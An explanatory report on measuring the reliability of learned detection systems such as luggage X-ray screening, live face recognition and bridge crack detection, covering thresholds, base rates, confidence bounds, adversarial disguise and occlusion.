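# Measuring the Reliability of AI Monitoring Systems on Hidden and Disguised Objects

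## What a monitoring system gets right and wrong

AI monitoring systems scan images, sound or sensor readings and pick out the few items that deserve a closer look. Airport operators run them on X-ray images of luggage, police forces on video of passing crowds, and engineers on photographs of bridges and pipelines. Other systems are used to detect gunshots or undeclared movements of nuclear material. Most current systems are trained on examples rather than programmed with hand-written rules. To build a pistol detector, for instance, developers show a statistical model, usually a neural network, thousands of labelled images and adjust it until its output separates the images with a pistol from those without.

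In this report, a *monitor* is a learned system that scores inputs and flags those whose score passes a threshold. Its *targets* are the objects or events it is meant to flag. A monitor's reliability is harder to measure than its users tend to expect. Targets are rare, so there are few examples to count, and some are partly hidden. People also try to evade detection: someone carrying a weapon through a checkpoint has a strong reason to learn what the monitor misses.

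### From score to alarm

The model gives each X-ray image of a bag a single number, called the score, which is higher the more the image resembles training examples that contained a target. Many systems use a scale from 0 to 1, but a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance that the bag contains a weapon. The operator picks a threshold, and the monitor flags every image whose score passes it. The remaining images form the unflagged stream, which nobody checks in ordinary operation.

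The scores of targets and harmless objects overlap. A hair dryer can score higher than a pistol scanned end-on, so no threshold sorts every bag correctly. Each input has one of four outcomes.

| | The monitor flags it | The monitor lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Target** | Hit | Miss |
| **Harmless input** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Two rates follow from the table. The detection rate is the share of targets that the monitor flags, or hits / (hits + misses). The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, or false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections).

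Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. In *Reliable and Valid Measures of Threat Detection Performance in X-ray Screening*, Hofer and Schwaninger describe the same effect in airport screeners. The day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, many screeners began to call a bag dangerous at the slightest doubt. They caught more threats and stopped more harmless bags, but their ability to tell the two apart stayed about the same. A detection rate quoted alone therefore proves little, since a screener who rejects every bag has a detection rate of 100%.

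Testers can measure how many correct matches a system loses when its threshold is raised to reduce false ones. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the face-search software behind the UK's Police National Database. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 99.9% of searches for people who were in the database, but it also returned a best match for people who weren't. A threshold of 0.9 eliminated false matches in the test but lowered the detection rate to 91.9%.

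The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a monitor's detection rate against its false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. It runs from the corner where the monitor flags nothing and both rates are zero to the corner where it flags everything and both are 100%. Random guessing gives the diagonal between these corners, and a good monitor's curve bends towards the corner with full detection and no false alarms. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The area is popular because it is a single number, but it averages over thresholds that no operator would use, while a monitor in service operates at one point on the curve. Other one-number summaries assume a particular shape for the curve. The most popular, d′, assumes a smooth curve, but two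 straight lines fitted better when Hofer and Schwaninger plotted the results of 62 screeners looking for bombs in X-ray images.

### Ten targets in ten thousand

Suppose a checkpoint screens 10,000 objects a day, 10 of which are targets. The base rate, which is the share of all inputs that are targets, is 0.1%. The monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Of the 10 targets it flags 9 and misses 1. Of the 9,990 harmless objects it flags 1%, or about 100. Staff therefore receive about 109 alarms on an average day, and 9 of them are real. The share of flagged inputs that are targets is called precision, and here it is 9 in 109, about 8%. With *b* for the base rate, *D* for the detection rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is

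precision = (*b* × *D*) / (*b* × *D* + (1 − *b*) × *F*)

Most people who hear "90%" and "1%" assume that an alarm is probably right. Psychologists call this mistake the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson illustrates it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both the sick and the healthy. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) applies the same warning to learned systems that look for structural damage, which is also rare.

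The formula shows that reducing false alarms at the checkpoint improves precision far more than catching more targets does. If the monitor caught every target but its false-alarm rate stayed the same, precision would rise only from 8% to 9%. Keeping detection at 90% and cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 47%. Axelsson found that the false-alarm rate also dominates in computer security. In his example, 2 in every 100,000 log records belonged to an intrusion, so even a detector that caught every intrusion needed a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real.

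According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live face recognition in 2024–25 were true, a precision above 99%. Precision is calculated only from alerts, so it does not measure how many wanted people walked past the cameras without triggering one.

Some other figures make the monitor look even better than it is. The checkpoint's monitor judges about 9,899 of 10,000 objects correctly, so its maker could advertise 99% accuracy. But letting every object through without a monitor would be 99.9% accurate, because only 0.1% of the objects are targets. Among the objects the monitor doesn't flag, 99.99% are not targets, which is less reassuring than it sounds because the share was already 99.9% before screening.

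Precision also changes when a monitor moves to a setting with a different proportion of targets. In a laboratory test where half the objects are targets, the same two rates give a precision of 99%. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) measured this effect on real financial data, using a fixed rule instead of a learned model. The rule classified each sudden jump in the price of stock-index futures as an economic announcement. The paper tested it on three sets of candidate dates for which official records showed the truth. Its precision was 100% where every candidate was a real announcement, 91% where 82% were real, and 18% where about 10% were real. Averaging the first two results would have given an estimate of 95.5% for the third set, while the formula, given the correct base rate, predicted 17.7%.

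A tester who wants laboratory results to still apply at a checkpoint should report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and let each site calculate precision from its own base rate. Testers often don't do this. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which covers scores that predict violent crime, notes that major validation studies of pretrial risk tools typically report the area under the ROC curve and rarely the precision at the threshold in use.

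### Partial inputs and disguised inputs

The detection rate also has a weakness, because it averages over all the targets in a test. Some targets are harder to detect than others, for two quite different reasons.

In a partial input, the target is only partly visible or recorded, though nobody meant to fool the monitor. For example, a knife may lie under a laptop, the noise of a passing lorry may obscure a gunshot, or rain may blur the camera's view. A disguised input is one that someone has altered so that the monitor will misjudge it.

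Hypothetical figures for the checkpoint illustrate why the difference matters. Suppose all its targets are knives and the test that produced the 90% contained three arrangements.

| Arrangement of the knife | Share of test cases | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| In plain view | 60% | 98% |
| Partly covered by other objects | 39% | 80% |
| Edge-on along a metal frame | 1% | 0% |

Multiplying each detection rate by its share and adding the results gives an average of 90%. This is a fair forecast as long as knives end up in bags by habit and accident. If conditions change, the tester needs only the new shares to update it. For example, if fuller bags in winter raise the covered share to 59% and lower the plain-view share to 40%, the average falls to 86%.

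Suppose a smuggler learns about the metal frame, and all ten knives arrive edge-on the next day. The monitor catches none of them and still raises its 100 or so false alarms. The test correctly gave that arrangement a weight of 1%, because that is how often it turns up by chance, but the smuggler now uses it every time. The weighted average of the detection rates is therefore the relevant figure for partial inputs, but the figure for disguised inputs is closer to the lowest rate.

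Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, trace the problem to the assumption, made in all ordinary testing, that the data a system meets in operation follow the same distribution as the data its designers collected. An adaptive opponent violates this assumption in ways that designers cannot easily predict. Methods for handling gradual changes in data, such as fuller bags in winter, do not solve the problem. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* that these methods let the data change over time but not in response to the classifier itself. In surveillance and fraud detection, the data do change in response to the classifier, and Dalvi and colleagues warn that performance can therefore fall quickly after deployment.

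Finding an input that a monitor gets wrong may take an attacker little effort. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) notes that an attacker can search for a single such input and then send it every time. *A Research Agenda* (2019) describes the crudest version, in which the attacker draws ordinary examples at random until the model gets one wrong, then submits copies of that one. The error rate can then go to 100%, whatever the average was. Against a monitor that misses 10% of targets, the search takes ten attempts on average. In software, those attempts can take almost no effort. The method probably works less well at a physical checkpoint, where each failure may end in arrest and no two scans of the same bag are quite identical.

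More ordinary testing does not reliably close the gap. If an arrangement the monitor handles badly makes up 1 in 10,000 natural cases, a test of 500 random cases has about a 5% chance of including it. An opponent who studies the monitor can look for such arrangements deliberately instead of sampling at random.

Sampling can still measure detection rates for some disguised objects. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that any procedure an attacker chooses without regard to the defender's model still defines a distribution. If smugglers wrap every pistol in the same foil out of habit, a tester can collect foil-wrapped pistols and measure how often the system detects them. If the attacker moves last and adapts the method to the model, there is no fixed distribution to sample.

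Planning for the lowest rate can be far too pessimistic. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two measures of how well a model handles small alterations of an image. One is the probability that the model still answers correctly when the alteration is random. The other is based on a search, within a size limit, for the single alteration that hurts the model most. *PRBench* describes the probability as the more practical measure, since many applications only need the risk to stay below an acceptable level. That seems right for rain and clutter, but with an opponent it is doubtful that anybody knows the probabilities. The paper's comparison of 229 trained models also suggests that good average performance does not ensure safety against the worst case. Training against worst-case alterations generally improved both measures, while training against random ones gave up some worst-case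 performance.

A better answer to the pessimism is to consider what an adversary loses by disguising an item. In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, the adversary alters an item only when the gain from fooling the classifier exceeds the loss from the change. A spammer, for example, will not rewrite an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells anything. The figure to look for is therefore the lowest detection rate among the disguises worth using, and a tester has to say which disguises those are.

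### Which targets, which conditions, which threshold

A detection rate of 90% is incomplete unless the report specifies which targets the monitor was tested on, the test conditions, and the alarm threshold. A false-alarm rate needs the same details, with harmless inputs in place of targets.

Detection rates can vary greatly with the kind of target, even when nobody is hiding anything. The price rule that Huang and colleagues studied caught 90% of central-bank statements but only about two thirds of the inflation and employment releases. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a detection rate of 89% for faces in a street crowd. People from acting and extras agencies and the Police Cadets played the targets, and organisers had told them not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera.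 The 89% rate may therefore not apply to a wanted person who keeps their head down.

That figure also varied with conditions, from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus. All the filming took place in bright sun. The size of the watchlist hardly affected detection, but false alarms rose in proportion to it, from about 1 in 57,000 passers-by with 1,800 faces on the list to about 1 in 5,700 with 18,000.

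The 89% applies to a threshold of 55 on that product's own scale, which can't be compared directly with the 0.9 threshold in the laboratory's earlier test of the police database software. In that earlier test, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 raised the false-match rate from zero to 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. A single false-match rate for all subjects would therefore have been inaccurate for each of these groups.

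The full result for the imaginary checkpoint would be that the system flags 90% of undisguised knives, in the test's mix of arrangements, at the threshold that flags 1% of harmless objects.

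## Estimating a detection rate from test trials

To estimate a detection rate, a tester shows the monitor a set of known targets and counts the hits. The count depends on what qualifies as a hit. This is obvious for a walk-through gate, which either sounds an alarm or stays silent. But a monitor that searches images usually draws a box around each suspected target, and the box seldom fits exactly, so the tester must decide how close a fit counts as a hit.

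Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, needed such a rule for a neural network that looks for fatigue cracks in photographs. They compared the network's boxes with boxes that people had drawn around the cracks by hand, and counted a hit if any one of these conditions held:

- The overlap was at least 0.2, where overlap means the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.
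- The network's box covered at least 80% of the hand-drawn box.
- At least 80% of the network's box lay inside the hand-drawn box.

This is a generous rule. If the hand-drawn box around a crack is 100 pixels long and 10 pixels wide, and the network marks only the middle 15 pixels of its length, the overlap is 0.15. The result is still a hit because the small box lies inside the large one. A box around the whole photograph would also be a hit. Stricter rules can reject a nearly correct box because cracks are long and thin. A box of exactly the right size that sits 5 pixels too high has an overlap of only 0.33, below the 0.5 threshold common in object-detection research. A box somewhere on the crack is good enough if a person checks every flagged photograph. An engineer who wants the network to measure the crack needs a stricter rule, which would give a lower detection rate for the same network.

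Boxes can also overlap a target by luck. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, tested three monitors on small defects in manufactured parts, using three imaging methods. Of 378 alarms, 230 marked an area that overlapped the real defect. Deng then compared the same alarms with the outlines of defects from other photographs. In eight of the nine combinations of monitor and imaging method, the overlap rate hardly changed. In one of those eight, the monitor raised an alarm in the right place for 68.7% of defects with the correct outlines and 68.0% with outlines from other photographs. A monitor can get this result by always marking the part of the image where defects usually lie. On a second dataset, of magnetic tiles, swapping the outlines cut the rate from 26% to 6% for one monitor and from 30% to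 7% for another, so the alarm locations there did depend on the defects. Any tester who scores hits by overlap could run this check without taking new photographs.

### Why 29 hits in 29 trials

Suppose the rule is fixed and the monitor finds 28 targets out of 29. The best estimate of its detection rate is 28/29, or 97%, but a worse monitor could have had a lucky day. The tester can allow for luck with a confidence bound, a limit computed so that the true value lies beyond it in only a stated share of repeated tests. For *x* hits in *n* independent trials, the exact 95% lower bound is the rate *L* that solves

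Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *L*^*k* × (1 − *L*)^(*n* − *k*) = 0.05, summed over *k* from *x* to *n*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of *n*. The left side is the probability that a monitor with detection rate *L* does at least as well as the one under test. At the bound, that probability is 5%, and at any lower rate it is smaller still. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson method. For 28 hits in 29 trials it gives 85%, well below the estimate of 97%. For 90 hits in 100 it gives 84%.

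With a perfect score, the sum reduces to *L*^*n*, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives *L* = 0.05^(1/*n*). This is 89.9% for 28 trials and 90.2% for 29, so 29 is the smallest number of trials that can show a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. Equivalently, a monitor that catches exactly 90% of targets would catch 29 in a row with a probability of 0.9^29, or 4.7%, which is below the 5% limit.

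If the monitor may miss one target, luck has more ways to help it, and the test has to be longer. At a true rate of 90%, the probability of at most one miss in *n* trials is

0.9^*n* + *n* × 0.1 × 0.9^(*n* − 1)

For 45 trials this is 5.2%, just too high, and for 46 it is 4.8%. Allowing two misses raises the requirement to 61 trials.

The aerospace industry uses these numbers to qualify the people who inspect hardware for cracks. According to *Data Points*, a column from the standards organisation ASTM, an inspector who finds 29 cracks out of 29 passes. One who misses a single crack may get 17 more, and passes by finding all of them, which makes 45 out of 46. This second chance lowers the confidence from 95% to about 93%, because an inspector with a true rate of 90% has a 4.7% chance of passing the first round and a further 2.5% chance of missing exactly one crack and then finding all 17 extra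 cracks, or 7.2% in total. A tester who wants the full 95% has to choose between 29 and 46 trials before starting.

Good monitors often fail a test that requires a perfect score in 29 trials. A monitor that catches 95% of targets fails 77% of the time, and one that catches 99% fails a quarter of the time. A failure is therefore weak evidence that the true detection rate is below 90%.

### Trials that repeat each other

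The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the next. Frames from the same video clip are far from independent. Suppose a tester films someone carrying a rifle past a camera ten times and takes 30 frames from each clip, for 300 frames in all. The frames in a clip have the same light, angle and clothing, so if the monitor finds the rifle in one frame, it will probably find it in the next.

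With *n* frames in total, *m* frames per clip and a correlation *ρ* between the results of any two frames in the same clip, the number of independent trials that would carry the same information is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

The correlation is 0 if the frames are independent and 1 if every frame in a clip gives the same result. Correlation multiplies the variance of the measured rate by the denominator, because each frame contributes its own variance plus a fraction *ρ* of that variance for each of the *m* − 1 other frames in its clip. With a correlation of 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the 300 frames are equivalent to about 19 independent trials.

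If the monitor found the rifle in all 300 frames, a tester who treated them as independent would report a lower bound of 99%. With 19 independent trials, the bound is only about 85%. Longer clips would hardly help, because with this correlation ten clips are equivalent to at most 20 independent trials, however many frames they contain. Adding ten new clips would double the information. A test without misses provides no information about the correlation, so the cautious choice is to count each clip as one trial.

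Repeated looks at the same object cause the same error. The US Department of Defense handbook *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), which engineers usually cite as MIL-HDBK-1823A, explains this with a barrel of red and green apples. Someone draws one apple, and five inspectors in turn agree that it is red. Their agreement shows that they are consistent, but they know no more about the proportion of red apples in the barrel than after the first look. A learned monitor is usually an even clearer case, because most run the same fixed calculation each time and so give the same file the same score.

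### The probability-of-detection curve

ASTM points out that the 29 targets must also be of the same type and size, because larger cracks are easier to find. Real cracks vary in size. Early testers pooled them and reported a single rate. Later testers sorted the cracks into size groups and calculated a rate for each, but the Department of Defense handbook explains that narrow groups held too few cracks for a reliable rate, while wide groups mixed cracks of very different sizes. Engineers now fit one smooth curve, called the probability-of-detection curve, to all the trials. It gives the detection rate as a function of a measured property of the target.

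The tester starts with targets whose size is known from some better measurement, runs the monitor at the threshold it will use in service, and records a hit or a miss for each. The usual model for such data is logistic regression:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁ × log(*a*)

Here *a* is the size of the target, *p* is the probability of detection, and β₀ and β₁ set the position and steepness of the curve. Sometimes the model fits better with *a* itself than with its logarithm. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, so *p* stays between 0 and 1.

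A computer finds β₀ and β₁ by trying different pairs of values. For each pair, it takes the curve's probability of a hit for every target the monitor found and of a miss for every target the monitor missed, then multiplies these probabilities together. The product is called the likelihood, and the best pair is the one with the largest likelihood.

Other pairs fit the data almost as well, and these determine the confidence band. Kompanets and colleagues keep a pair if twice the difference between its log-likelihood and the best one is at most 5.99, a limit taken from the chi-squared distribution. Each remaining pair gives a curve, and at each size the band runs from the lowest curve to the highest.

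Two sizes summarise the result. The first, a90, is the size at which the best curve reaches 90%. It is only a best estimate, so in about half of all experiments it is smaller than the true value, which is dangerous because it makes the system look better than it is. Engineers therefore prefer a90/95, the size at which the lower confidence bound reaches 90%. In 95% of similar experiments, a90/95 is larger than the true a90. This fits the Department of Defense's aim for a test, which is to find the largest crack the system can miss rather than the smallest it can find.

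The handbook recommends at least 60 targets for hit-or-miss data and notes that 120 would give a considerably more precise estimate. It also recommends having at least three times as many places without a flaw as targets, partly to measure false alarms and partly so that inspectors can't pass by guessing.

For years, the figure of 60 targets was based only on experience. Annis and Gandossi (2012), in *Influence of Sample Size and Other Factors on Hit/Miss Probability of Detection*, checked it by simulating experiments with a known detection curve. With 30 or 45 targets, the calculation sometimes failed to reach an answer or gave a nonsensical one, such as a curve that fell as cracks got larger. Using 90 targets was often worth the money, but adding more beyond that helped less.

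The choice of target sizes mattered about as much as the number of targets. In one set of simulations, the true a90 was 0.264 in arbitrary units. Sixty targets spread evenly around the middle of the curve gave an a90/95 of 0.314, about 19% above the true a90. When all 60 came from the lower half of the curve, the monitor detected only about 6, and a90/95 rose to 0.392. Very large and very small targets add little information because the tester can predict whether the monitor will detect them. Annis and Gandossi recommend sizes that cover detection rates from about 3% to 97%, which requires a fair guess at the curve before the experiment.

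The advice about large targets has an important exception. The standard model assumes that the detection rate approaches 100% as targets grow, which can be false when something blocks the view. If a girder hides 15% of the places where cracks occur, the detection rate can't exceed 85% for a crack of any length, so a90 doesn't exist, though the software may still print one. Annis and Gandossi warn of this and note that only misses among the large targets would reveal the limit. They give an extended model with two more parameters, for the lowest and highest rates the curve can reach.

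ASTM's *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* avoids the problem by assuming that nothing obstructs the flaws in the test pieces. Obstruction is the main difficulty for luggage or street cameras. A tester can measure its effect by plotting the detection rate against the visible fraction, which is the share of the target's outline visible to the sensor, instead of against size.

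### Cracks in steel bridges

Kompanets and colleagues aimed to draw such a curve for a learned monitor and compare it with the curves engineers use for human inspectors. Their dataset contained 6,163 photographs from routine bridge inspections, taken 0.5 to 5 metres away, with the usual dirt, oil stains and insects. The dataset had no record of crack lengths, but inspectors had marked the length on the steel in 239 photographs. The researchers used these for the curve and kept them out of the training data.

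They set the threshold at 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the network flagged almost anything that resembled a crack. At that setting, it missed 10% of cracks and raised false alarms in 20% of images. They consider this a reasonable trade-off because a person can dismiss a false alarm quickly, while a missed crack may endanger the bridge.

The fitted curve has β₀ = −1.890 and β₁ = 0.858, using natural logarithms and length in millimetres. For a 50 mm crack, the right side of the equation is −1.890 + 0.858 × 3.912 = 1.467. The odds of detection are e^1.467, or 4.3 to 1, so the detection rate is 81%. The table gives the same calculation for other lengths, alongside two published curves for human inspectors. One comes from an experiment by Campbell and colleagues on steel bridges. The other is a recommendation by the engineering company DNV GL, based partly on data and partly on expert opinion.

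| Crack length | Network | Inspectors (Campbell) | Inspectors (DNV GL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| 50 mm | 81% | 62% | 57% |
| 100 mm | 89% | 81% | 72% |
| 150 mm | 92% | 92% | 79% |
| 300 mm | 95% | over 99% | 88% |

The network's a90 is about 117 mm, compared with 139 mm and 372 mm for the two human curves. All three values are best estimates and don't include the safety margin of an a90/95.

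The researchers simulated bridge inspections and added up the length of the cracks each method missed. With an average crack of 37 mm and a moderate spread of sizes, the network missed 22% of the total length, compared with 41% and 47% for the human curves. With an average crack of 372 mm, the network missed 4%, less than DNV GL's 10% but more than Campbell's 0.7%.

The Campbell curve may be unreliable at both ends. The experiment included no cracks longer than about 137 mm, so the curve's near-perfect detection rate at 300 mm is an extrapolation. The curve's formula also gives a 38% chance of finding a crack of zero length. The comparison is most reliable in the middle of the table, where the network clearly does better.

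Picture quality strongly affected detection. When the researchers added resolution, measured in pixels per millimetre of steel, to the model, the fit improved far more than chance would explain. For a 50 mm crack, the extended model gives a detection rate of 32% at 0.5 pixels per millimetre, 76% at 3 and 95% at 17. They conclude that the network needs more than 3 pixels per millimetre to beat conventional inspection, which for a typical drone camera means flying within about 3 metres. The single curve in the table therefore averages over whatever distances the inspectors chose, and a drone flown further away would have a lower detection rate.

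The way the photographs were collected is a more serious problem for the comparison with people. All 239 came from inspections in which a person had already found and measured every crack shown, so the test could not include cracks that people overlook. The network's curve therefore estimates its chance of detecting a crack that a person has already found, whereas the human curves estimate the chance that a person finds a crack in the first place, which is harder. It is unknown how much of the network's lead would remain in a fair comparison. That would require the network and human inspectors to search the same steel, ideally in the field, with the true cracks established by a better method.

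The inspectors' marks are a second source of doubt. Every photograph used to estimate the curve has them, because they were the only record of crack length, and inspectors had sometimes also scraped off paint to expose the tips of a crack. Some of the training photographs also contain marks, so a neural network could learn to associate chalk or bare metal with cracks and then do worse on steel that no one has inspected. A tester could check this by digitally erasing the marks and running the network again, or by adding similar marks to photographs of sound steel and counting the false alarms.

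The researchers also randomly split the rest of the collection by photograph, so pictures of the same bridge, or even the same crack, may appear in both the training data and the test. The collection consists of damaged structures, so the 20% false-alarm figure may not hold for the long stretches of undamaged steel that make up most of a bridge.

The network could still help a human inspector. Kompanets and colleagues recommend combining the two, and they cite a small study of concrete in which an inspector found 90% of cracks with computer help and 60% without. To be useful in this way, the network only has to find some cracks that the inspector misses, but a set of photographs in which the inspector missed nothing can't show whether it does.

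### A good ranking and a poor detection rate

For the industrial defects that Deng studied, the area under the ROC curve, which measures ranking, was a poor guide to the detection rate at a fixed threshold. Many developers would have used this measure to summarise the bridge network.

Deng trained the monitors only on photographs of defect-free parts, and they gave a high score to anything that looked unusual. Deng then scored 150 more photographs of good parts and set the threshold at the 142nd-lowest score. The binomial calculation shows, with at least 95% confidence, that no more than 10% of future good parts will score above this threshold. It assumes that the 150 photographs are independent and that the factory doesn't change.

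The best monitor had a nearly perfect average area under the curve, 0.974, for one imaging method. At the chosen threshold, it flagged 71% of the small defects. Deng repeated the experiment three times, each time drawing different photographs for the monitor's reference set, the threshold and the false-alarm check. The area under the curve varied by only about 0.006, but the detection rate for the same 33 defects ranged from 45.5% (15 defects) to 87.9% (29 defects).

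The area averages over every pairing of a defective part with a good one, so a few odd photographs hardly affect it. The threshold depends on a handful of the highest scores among the 150 good parts. If many defects score just above or just below the threshold, a small shift in it changes the result for all of them. The area also covered larger defects that the detection rate left out, which may explain part of the gap between 0.974 and 71%. That difference can't explain why the detection rate varied between repetitions, because the defects were identical each time. A single run could have produced a detection rate of either 45.5% or 87.9%, with nearly the same area.

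Showing a lower false-alarm rate takes far more data. Suppose a tester sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* harmless inputs. The false-alarm rate will be above 1% only if all *m* score below the level that 1% of harmless inputs exceed. The chance of that is 0.99^*m*, which drops under 5% only when *m* reaches 299. Deng lists 29 good parts for a claim of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. With 150, a tester can't claim a rate below about 2%.

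The Department of Defense handbook is much less demanding here. Its minimum is 100 chances of a false alarm to support a rate below 1%, and 1,000 to support a rate below 0.1%. These minimums are too small for 95% confidence. Even with no false alarms in 100 trials, the 95% upper bound on a monitor's false-alarm rate is 3%.

### Average curves and the hardest targets

A probability-of-detection curve still averages over cracks of the same size, which can differ in shape, angle and surroundings. A 90% rate at some size could mean that every crack of that size has a 90% chance of detection. It could also mean that the monitor finds 90% of those cracks every time and never finds the other 10%.

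The two cases can be distinguished only by looking at each crack more than once. Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026) did this with X-ray images of welds in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*. Making more than a hundred real cracks of controlled depth would have been very expensive, so they generated 105 with a physics simulator, which is what "model-assisted" means. Five people then searched all the images twice, about a week apart. This produced 1,050 results from only 105 cracks, and Xia and colleagues warn that treating the results as independent would make the confidence intervals too narrow.

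They imagined that each look has its own detection limit, the depth a crack would need for that person to just see it, and split this limit into parts:

limit = μ + crack effect + inspector effect + effect of the particular pairing + chance variation

The average limit μ was 33.4 microns. The standard deviation was 14.9 microns between cracks, but only 4.1 between inspectors, 2.1 for chance variation from one look to the next, and 0.8 for the pairing of crack and inspector. Much of the variation between cracks has physical causes. Turning a tight crack by a few degrees relative to the X-ray beam can change it from easily visible to invisible, and the same crack is harder to see in a thick part of the weld.

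The average curve combines all four sources of variation. Adding their variances gives a total standard deviation of 15.6 microns, which puts the average a90 at about 53 microns. A lower-quantile curve is more cautious. At each depth, it gives the detection rate that most combinations of crack and inspector (for example, nine in ten) exceed.

Xia and colleagues leave the calculation of such curves to future work, but their estimates allow a rough calculation. For a crack 45 microns deep, the average detection rate is 77%, while the curve that nine in ten combinations exceed is practically zero. At 53 microns, the average reaches 90%, but the lower curve is only at about 46%. The lower curve passes 90% at 56 microns.

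So the 77% detection rate at 45 microns comes mostly from a mixture of cracks that people almost always see and cracks they almost never see. The same person looking again would find few of the missed cracks, but an image from a different angle might reveal more, because the angle is part of what hides them.

The same method can produce a curve for each inspector. The best and worst of the five inspectors differed by roughly 6 microns in the crack depth they needed, and two of the five had no previous experience. For a learned monitor, the camera, site or training run could replace the inspector in the model. Following earlier work, Xia and colleagues suggest that when safety is at stake, it may be better to report a lower quantile with a confidence bound than the average. The bound accounts for uncertainty from limited testing, and the quantile accounts for cracks that are harder to find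 than others of the same size.

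## How detection falls as less of the target is visible

The tests on bridges and welds related detection to crack size. For luggage and street cameras, occlusion, or how much of the target something else covers, often matters more. *GateTrace* (He, Yu and Wong, 2026) studied software that counts people walking through a football stadium's tunnels by following each person from frame to frame. The software recorded 80% of crossings by people in clear view (103 of 129) but only 29% of those by people who were mostly obscured (40 of 138).

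The stadium data did not identify individuals across frames, so the researchers could not check whether the software had counted the right person. They repeated the test on MOT20, a public collection of crowd videos with each pedestrian's identity, position and visibility. These are the results on two of the videos for ByteTrack, one of the tracking programs they tested:

| Visible share of the person | Crossings | Recorded | Detection rate |
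|---|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 210 | 206 | 98% |
| 50–75% | 163 | 149 | 91% |
| 25–50% | 171 | 142 | 83% |
| Under 25% | 180 | 83 | 46% |
| All | 724 | 580 | 80% |

The detection rate falls by 15 points over the first three bands and by another 37 in the last.

The annotations are also less certain in the last band, because annotators have to guess where a hidden person is. Two people reviewed 34 of those crossings on video and agreed on only 18 before discussing their answers. ByteTrack had missed eight of these 18, so doubtful annotations can't fully explain the low rate.

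### How testers measure the visible fraction

An annotator can trace the visible part of a target in an image, but calculating the visible fraction also requires the target's full outline, including the hidden parts.

If the target was first in plain view, the tester knows its full outline. In *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification*, Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues (2022) used software to outline pedestrians in unobstructed pictures, pasted objects over them and outlined the parts still visible. A tester with a three-dimensional scan can instead count the points on the target that are hidden behind another surface. *SpatialMosaic* (2025) uses this method and separately calculates how much of the target lies outside the picture.

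Gilroy and colleagues propose a way to estimate how much of a person is visible in an ordinary photograph. A program locates 17 key points on the body, such as shoulders, knees and ankles, and determines which are visible. Each body part counts as a fixed share of the body, adapted from a rule doctors use to estimate the extent of burns. The head is 9%, the upper and lower torso are 18% each, and the upper and lower halves of each leg are 9% each. If a parked car hides both legs, the person is 4 × 9% = 36% hidden and 64% visible.

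Many benchmarks, the shared test sets used to compare systems, instead use boxes to estimate how much of a person is visible. Annotators draw one box around the visible part and another around their guess at the whole body, and the visible fraction is the first box's area divided by the second's. Legs make up roughly half of a standing adult's height, so this method would put the pedestrian behind the car at about 50% hidden. On 200 test images, the key-point method came closer to the true pixel count than the box method of CityPersons, a leading benchmark. In other benchmarks, annotators choose a label such as "partially occluded" without measuring.

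Benchmarks also set different boundaries between categories, as Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability*. The last column of this table applies the definitions they list to a person who is 36% hidden.

| Benchmark | Low | Partial | Heavy | Label at 36% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroCity Persons | under 40% | 40–80% | over 80% | Low |
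| Tsinghua–Daimler | under 10% | 10–40% | 41–80% | Partial |
| Multispectral Pedestrian | – | up to 50% | over 50% | Partial |
| Caltech Pedestrian | – | 1–35% | 35–80% | Heavy |
| CityPersons | – | under 35% | 35–75% | Heavy |

A detector that finds 70% of the "heavily occluded" people in CityPersons may be worse than one that finds 60% of those in EuroCity Persons, because the EuroCity Persons label starts at 80% hidden, a higher threshold than in CityPersons.

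Even within one benchmark, categories can differ in more than occlusion. KITTI, a collection of street scenes, has a category called "difficult to see". Many pedestrians in KITTI are also small, distant or badly lit, so a low detection rate in that category may have several causes.

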